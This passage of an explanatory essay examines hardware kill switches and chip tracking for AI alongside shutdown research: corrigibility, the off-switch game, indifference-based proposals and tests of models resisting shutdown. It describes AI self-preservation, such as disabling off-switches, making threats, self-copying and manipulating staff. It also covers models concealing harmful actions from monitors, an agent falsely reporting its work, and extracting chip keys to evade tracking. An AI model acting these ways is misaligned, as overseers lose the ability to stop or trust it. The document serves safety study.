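In an August 2025 article, NVIDIA argues that a built-in kill switch creates a single point of failure and a permanent flaw that the user can't control. It points out that its processors are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems, and compares the switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the customer's parking brake. It accepts features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because those are optional and the user controls them.

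NVIDIA's historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications, but the government kept a way to obtain the keys. NVIDIA says that researchers found fundamental flaws in the system and that the government's access undermined users' confidence in it.

The comparison is partly right. Clipper also depended on keys that somebody had to guard, and customers had to trust a government not to abuse them. But stealing Clipper's keys would have exposed private conversations, whereas a licence key only controls whether a chip runs. Clipper's best-known flaw, which Matt Blaze of AT&T published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. The owner of a chip with a shutdown switch may similarly find a way to disable the switch and keep using the chip.

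Other parts of NVIDIA's case are weaker. Petrie and CNAS propose mechanisms that buyers would know about, rather than the secret backdoors that NVIDIA attacks. NVIDIA's points about medical scanners and games consoles don't apply if the rule covers only high-performance chips for data centres. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that these made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. NVIDIA also already relies on a central key, because its chips accept any firmware that carries its signature. Someone who stole the signing key might be able to write an update that disabled the chips, though somebody would still have to install it.

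NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the answer. Customers may prefer a rival's chip if they think an American official can turn NVIDIA's off, and new controls cost money to build. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that the company long resisted tighter export controls. That interest doesn't make its security argument wrong, and independent critics have made the same point about distrust abroad. In *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, Castro noted in 2024 that American officials were alarmed that China might remotely disable cars and port cranes in the United States. He expected other countries, including close allies, to feel the same about American chips.

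### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain possible backdoors in the H20, a less powerful chip that NVIDIA designed for sale in China under American export rules. Washington had agreed shortly before to let sales resume. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by American experts that NVIDIA's technology for tracking and remotely disabling chips was mature.

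NVIDIA denied that the H20 had any backdoor and published its article against kill switches days later. Nobody has publicly shown that the chip contains one. China also had its own reason to discourage purchases, since it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. But the dispute shows that a proposal can reduce trust in a manufacturer before anyone has built the mechanism. A manufacturer has no easy way to prove that a chip with billions of transistors lacks a hidden circuit.

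### What the Chip Security Act would require

American lawmakers' main proposal, the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, aims to find chips rather than stop them. The Standard reports that chip makers would have to track the location of advanced AI processors and tell the government if they suspected that prohibited users had obtained them. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the bill as drafted would accept site inspections, company statements, or a signal from the chip.

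In the signal method, a trusted server sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. The message has to go both ways and can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond, so a reply after $t$ milliseconds proves that the signing key is within $150t$ km of the server. A chip in Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so its reply to a server there would take at least 17 milliseconds. If the server accepts only replies within 5 milliseconds, the chip can't pass as one in Singapore. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

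However, the timing shows where the key is, which may not be where the chip is. A smuggler who extracted the key from the chip could leave it on a computer in Singapore, which would respond as if the chip were there. The attacks on trusted execution environments are therefore a problem for tracking as well, even though a tracker can't stop a chip from running.

One clause keeps the bill from requiring either a kill switch or geofencing, which would restrict a chip to certain places, according to Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, a summary of the Senate bill, says that location checks would apply within 180 days. The Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to assess further mechanisms, including tamper protection and ways to verify what a chip is computing. If it judged them appropriate, it could require them within two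 more years.

The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). By November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to a Senate committee that smugglers had taken computers with the company's chips into China, but he denied that NVIDIA had knowingly broken export rules, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Steinhauser, whose advocacy group also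 supports the AI Kill Switch Act, estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass.

The chip industry's position on tracking has been inconsistent. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. NVIDIA has not confirmed this, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company announced at the end of November that some overseas cloud providers would have to verify where its chips are.

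Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Foster plans a bill next year that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate. That would bring back the questions about keys that the present bill mostly avoids.

### Sharing and limiting the power to stop chips

One way to protect against key theft and loss is to divide the authority among several holders and require some of them to sign each licence. Suppose that each year, each holder has a 5% chance of having their key stolen and a separate 5% chance of losing it, independently of the other holders.

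| Arrangement | Thieves can issue licences | Nobody can issue licences | Holders who must refuse to stop every chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| Two holders, either can sign | 9.75% | 0.25% | 2 |
| Two holders, both must sign | 0.25% | 9.75% | 1 |
| Five holders, any three must sign | 0.12% | 0.12% | 3 |

With two holders, improving protection against theft weakens protection against loss, and vice versa. Requiring three signatures out of five improves both. The benefit shrinks if the holders have something in common, such as the same security software or a government that can give orders to all of them.

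The last column matters because a dead man's switch stops a chip when the holders do nothing. Ansari describes a proposal by Petrie and colleagues in which all or a majority of a group of governments would have to approve licences. Requiring unanimity would let any one government shut down every chip by refusing to sign. A majority rule prevents that, but three of the five holders would then have to agree to stop the chips in an emergency. Ansari notes that nobody has built a prototype of this kind of shared control, and that designers still have to decide what happens when a holder doesn't respond.

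Open designs address the fear of hidden functions. If a guarantee processor used OpenTitan or Caliptra, Chinese and American engineers could read the plans and look for mistakes before the factory made them permanent. They would still need to know that the finished chip matched the plans. Petrie suggests taking apart a random sample of chips and photographing their circuits. This could reveal a change to a whole production run but would probably miss one made to a few chips for a particular customer.

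Limiting what the switch can do reduces the harm from every kind of misuse, but it also makes the switch less effective. An authority that could only slow chips down would be less dangerous in the wrong hands, and less useful against a model that needs little computing. A tracker can't shut chips down at all, so it couldn't be used against a hospital's computers or to stop a smuggled chip.

The most promising safeguard is to limit whose chips a key controls. If OpenAI wants to be able to stop its own agents, it can hold the keys to its own machines without giving a foreign government or chip maker any power over them. This meets most of NVIDIA's objections, because the switch belongs to the user. OpenAI would still have to guard the keys from its own agents, which got hold of stored credentials in July 2026. But only an outside authority could stop an owner who wants to keep a dangerous model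 running. Regulators most want the hardware for this purpose, which also raises the hardest questions about theft, coercion and abuse.

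## What does training provide that hardware cannot?

Suppose a company asks an agent to clear old files out of a shared folder. The machine has loaded approved weights and the chip has a valid licence. The agent might check which files people still use, ask about the doubtful ones and delete the rest, or it might delete everything and falsely report that it had checked. Both take very little computing, and the chip will run either. What the agent does depends mostly on the model's training.

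Hardware can cut off a model's computing power, but it can't make the model use that power well. If a model clearing a folder began deleting files that should be kept, halting the chip would save them if somebody noticed in time, but the folder would still need clearing. A trained model can refuse one request and help with the next, ask a question, or give an answer and admit that it is unsure. A model may run for months before anyone has a reason to stop it, and during that time its honesty and care come from training, with some help from software filters and permissions.

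### Why a model's attitude to shutdown still matters

A switch makes the model's own attitude irrelevant only for some systems. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. MuZero almost certainly does not know that people can switch it off or have any way to stop them, so whether it shuts down depends only on what they want. With a more powerful agent, it also depends on what the agent wants, by which Thornley means only that the agent acts as if it had a goal.

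Such an agent could disable a software off-switch, make threats, or copy itself to new servers. A switch in the chip would survive an attack on the software, but it wouldn't stop the agent from persuading staff that an alarm was false, or from starting a copy on a chip without one.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue in *Corrigibility* that it is unwise to build "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", because an AI more intelligent than its designers might get around limits that looked solid to them. They compare this to adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil in a toaster that burns bread. Their objection is a good reason not to depend on hardware alone, but developers still have reason to include hardware limits because they can't yet confirm what a model has learned in training.

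### Corrigibility

Soares and colleagues call an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. A corrigible AI would do four things:

- tolerate, and preferably help, people who try to change it or switch it off
- not manipulate or deceive them
- repair safety measures that break, or at least report the fault
- keep itself correctable as it changes, and build only new agents that are correctable too

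A shutdown switch in a chip helps turn an AI system off but does little else. Nayebi (2026) presents corrigibility as a more neutral target than specifying everything that people value.

Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep running. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Designers can reward the agent for shutting down when somebody presses a button, but depending on the size of the reward, the agent may gain by preventing the press or by causing it. Suppose a task is worth 10 points and there is a 50% chance that somebody will press the button. The agent can give up one point of the task's value to lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. The table shows the points it can expect.

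| Reward for shutting down | Leaves the button alone | Works to prevent a press | Works to cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.0 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 16 | 13.0 | 9.7 | 15.3 |

Suppose an agent expects to earn 10 points from its task. If it gets 4 points when its shutdown button is pressed, it does best by interfering with the button. If it gets 16, it does best by getting people to press the button, and Soares and colleagues warn that it might deliberately do harm to make that happen. A reward of 10 removes both incentives, but only while the task stays worth 10 points. If the agent's prospects improve to 20 points, it again does best by interfering.

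Stuart Armstrong, one of Soares's co-authors, developed a technique called utility indifference, which keeps adjusting the reward to equal what the agent would expect if nobody pressed the shutdown button. One of the two faults Soares and colleagues found in their version is that an agent writing software for heavy machinery would not make even the smallest sacrifice to ensure that the machinery obeys a shutdown command, because the adjustment compensates the agent for losing the ability to shut down fully.

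The other fault appears when a coin toss gives the agent 10 points for heads and nothing for tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5 points. If it builds a small arm that presses its own shutdown button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected value without a press is 10. The adjusted reward gives the same 10 for a shutdown. The agent therefore builds the arm, as though pressing the button could prevent tails. Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) describes such an agent as effectively assuming that a shutdown instruction can't occur.

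*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines a cruder form of indifference, in which the agent neither gains nor loses by avoiding the button. Any slight advantage, such as a use for the resources that the button takes up, then determines whether the agent avoids the button.

These results concern idealised agents that maximise a score. Language models learn habits from examples and may not behave that way, so the results don't predict what a given model will do. They do show that the goal "let people switch you off, and otherwise do your job" is much harder to specify than it sounds.

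### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a different reason for an AI to accept shutdown. In the paper, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off. The human's decision is evidence about whether the action was a good idea.

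Suppose the robot gives an action a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the human and a 0.4 probability of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-20) = -2$$

and switching off is worth 0. A faultless human would allow the action only if it was good, so deferring is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$$

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, stopping a good action or allowing a bad one. Deferring is then worth

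$$0.6(1-e) \times 10 + 0.4e \times (-20) = 6 - 14e$$

This is better than switching off as long as $e$ is below 3/7, or about 43%. If the human decided by tossing a coin, the value would fall to −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

The advantage of deferring shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. The last column below gives the error rate at which deferring stops being better than the robot's best alternative.

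| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a faultless human | Human error rate at which the advantage ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | No advantage at any rate |

A robot that is certain its action is good gains nothing by deferring to a human. It expects a payoff of 10 if it acts and $10(1-e)$ if it defers, where $e$ is the chance of human error, so any chance of error makes deferring worse. Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't offer its passenger an off-switch. But a robot that is certain and wrong would ignore the human for the same reason.

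Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. In a model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots with more uncertainty than the evidence justified had a stronger incentive to defer but produced less value. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

The game also assumes that the robot's goal is to benefit the human, but training has to give it that goal. Soares and colleagues had already described how this can go wrong. Suppose developers tell an AI to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies them. It might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. It is uncertain about what satisfies people, but not about the mistaken goal it was given. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the robot in their model can learn about the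 human's wishes only from the switch. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn from those, and then decide for itself.

### Agents with no preference about when they stop

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) extends this kind of game with an explicit shutdown instruction, which the AI can block or cause. It recommends incomplete preferences and non-Archimedean utilities as well as uncertainty. Incomplete preferences are also the basis of Thornley's work.

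Thornley proved three theorems about agents whose preferences satisfy some ordinary-looking conditions. An agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. An agent that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up now to influence the button later. A safe agent must therefore violate at least one of the conditions, so designers can look for safe designs by considering which conditions an agent could violate.

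In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, so they can't rank all their options. A run is everything the agent does until it shuts down. For example, a badly trained agent might aim only to make paperclips. It would prefer making ten paperclips to making five in a one-hour run, but it would have no preference between making five in a one-hour run and a thousand in a two-hour run, and would pick between them at random. Thornley argues that, given some further conditions, the agent won't give up anything to extend its run, so it won't resist shutdown even though its aim is wrong.

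He offers this as a third line of defence, behind training models to do what people want and training them not to resist shutdown. Both depend on complicated human judgements. For example, avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resistance, but avoiding it by doing good work does not. A lack of preference about length is simpler, and he expects it to be easier to teach.

The training method reduces the reward when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. Thornley, Roman and Ziakas (2024) introduced it with very simple agents, and *Towards shutdownable agents* then applied it to four language models with between 8 and 20 billion weights. In one test question, a model writing a legal summary has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, with a score of 9. It can work on a script that raises the chance of a late shutdown to 75%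 but lowers the score by two points in either case. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so a model that maximises its expected score will write it. A model that is neutral about when it is shut down won't, because it would score lower whether shutdown came early or late.

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the method reduced the share of answers in which the model made a sacrifice to influence shutdown by 5 to 20 percentage points. Where there was little to gain, the reduction was 17 to 27 points. The models remained almost as good at choosing the better work among options of the same length. These figures come from a rerun in October 2026, after the researchers found that the order of the options had partly caused their earlier results. The models were answering written questions about shutdown, so the results are weak evidence of how an agent would behave if it could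 really prevent shutdown. Because the new behavior comes from fine-tuning, further fine-tuning could presumably remove it.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that the method's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. In a simple game where an agent collects coins and can press a button to play for longer, a neutral agent still chooses the short game about half the time, however many coins the long one offers. This is a drawback because people often want a useful system to keep running.

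Thorstad also thinks Thornley's theorems leave out what happens when somebody asks the agent to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk than drop it, but drops it when told. An urgent demand to stop also suggests that carrying on may be dangerous, so an agent with even a moderate concern for people's wishes might comply. This argument is close to the reasoning of the off-switch game and relies on the same success in training. Thorstad replies that failing to do everything people want is very different from causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

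The disagreement is largely about how well trained behaviour carries over to new situations. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár showed that an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in some unfamiliar settings if training does not constrain its goals there at all. Thorstad answers that current models generalise, so one that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino snake either. That is persuasive for ordinary cases, but an emergency may differ from the training examples in ways nobody anticipated.

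### Making shutdown the goal

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops a proposal, which earlier researchers had also explored, to give an AI the main goal of shutting itself down. The AI would do useful work only if it couldn't reach its off-switch. Developers would put the switch behind a barrier weak enough for any AI with a worrying ability to get through, then surround that barrier with a second one as strong as they can make it. For example, if they worried about an AI gaining free access to the internet, they could set up a public web page that shuts the AI down at the first visit. An AI that gained such access would then visit the page to shut itself down.

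This is the agent from the bottom row of the button table, except that it has an easy route instead of a harmful one. Conitzer imagines a virtual button, but the button could also operate a switch in the chip, so that training supplied the decision and hardware carried it out.

He lists many ways for it to go wrong. The AI might shut itself down destructively, or first create other AIs to make sure it stays off. People might come to depend on it before it finally found the switch. They might also respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner barrier until it no longer protected them. Conitzer sketches a proof that the scheme would keep developers from ever building a dangerous AI, but it needs four strong assumptions:

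- Every dangerous ability requires more skill than reaching the switch does.
- Developers test an AI that can reach the switch before they build a dangerous one.
- That AI does shut itself down at once.
- Developers then stop building stronger ones.

Only the third is about the AI's behaviour. The others depend on how abilities develop and on whether people act with restraint.

### Do current models accept shutdown?

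In tests by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, some leading models interfered with a software shutdown that would have cut short their task. The researchers concluded that such resistance can be hard to eliminate in some systems. According to Thorstad, an instruction to allow the shutdown reduced interference to 2% or less in two of the three most capable models, but only to 72% in the third.

Thorstad thinks the results show little about dangerous situations, because they come from a single task that involved no serious harm, and one of the 13 models accounted for most of the remaining interference. The models had also been told to finish their work and had no reason to think the shutdown mattered. He adds that Google DeepMind's interpretability team ended the interference in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply, or why the shutdown was happening.

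This makes it less likely that the models had anything like a drive to survive. But an operator in an emergency may not have time to find the right wording. The models also interfered only with software, which would not have affected a stop built into the chip's circuits. The tests therefore support having a second way to stop a model, whatever explains the behaviour.

### Can each make up for the other's failures?

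Suppose training fails in 10% of dangerous cases and hardware, including whatever triggers it, also fails in 10%. The chance that both fail is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{training fails}) \times P(\text{hardware fails, given that training has failed})$$

If the failures are independent, the last term is still 10% and both fail in 1% of cases. If the failures share causes, the last term is higher. The table shows the number of failures in 1,000 dangerous cases.

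| | Independent failures | Some shared causes | The same causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training fails | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Hardware fails | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Both fail | 10 | 50 | 100 |

The first two rows are the same in every column, so testing each safeguard separately can't show how well they work together. Testers have to check how the hardware performs in cases where training has already failed.

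A model that hides its behaviour is the most worrying cause of failure shared by training and hardware shutdown. If training has accidentally taught a model to conceal harmful actions, the monitor may miss them and never send the order to stop. Conitzer raises this problem for tripwires, which monitor an AI for dangerous thoughts or actions. People may not know what to look for, especially if the AI avoids detection.

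People and procedures can also cause training and hardware constraints to fail together. If developers use the same safety evaluation to approve a model's behaviour and to decide whether to sign its weights, any problem the evaluation misses passes both checks. A thief who steals both the weights and the licence key can remove the model's refusals and keep the chip running. A model that has learned to manipulate people may persuade staff not to use the shutdown switch.

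Engineers can reduce the overlap by using triggers that don't rely on the model's self-reports, such as a physical limit on outgoing data. The trigger also needs as much protection as the circuit it controls. Ma and Forzani specify that the path from detection to throttling should lie entirely within the same protected domain, because otherwise the model might interfere with the signal.

Good training can also make the hardware more reliable. A corrigible model that noticed a broken shutdown switch would report it, and one that wrote software for other machines would make sure they could be shut down too.

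Except where noted, each row of the final table applies to a machine with a working stop, a licence counter, a check on weights and a limit on outgoing data.

| Failure | What training can do | What hardware can do | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives a confident false answer | Make such answers rarer | Nothing | Training |
| An agent is about to delete files that people need | Teach it to ask first | Nothing, unless somebody notices in time | Training |
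| A licensed user asks for a fraudulent email | Teach the model to refuse | Nothing, because the licence covers the work | Training |
| Someone tries to load weights after fine-tuning away the refusals | Nothing, because the refusals are gone | Reject the altered file | Hardware |
| A smuggler runs a stolen chip | Nothing | Halt when the allowance runs out | Hardware |
| An operator orders an agent to stop in the middle of a task | Teach it to comply and leave its work in a safe state | Halt the chip if it doesn't comply | Both |
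| An agent has a chance to copy its own weights to another machine | Teach it not to | Slow the transfer enough for people to notice | Both |
| An approved model has learned to hide harmful actions | Nothing, because training has already failed | Nothing, because no trigger occurs | Neither |
| Someone fine-tunes a downloaded model and runs it on an older chip | Slow the removal of its refusals at best | Nothing, because the chip has no controls | Neither |
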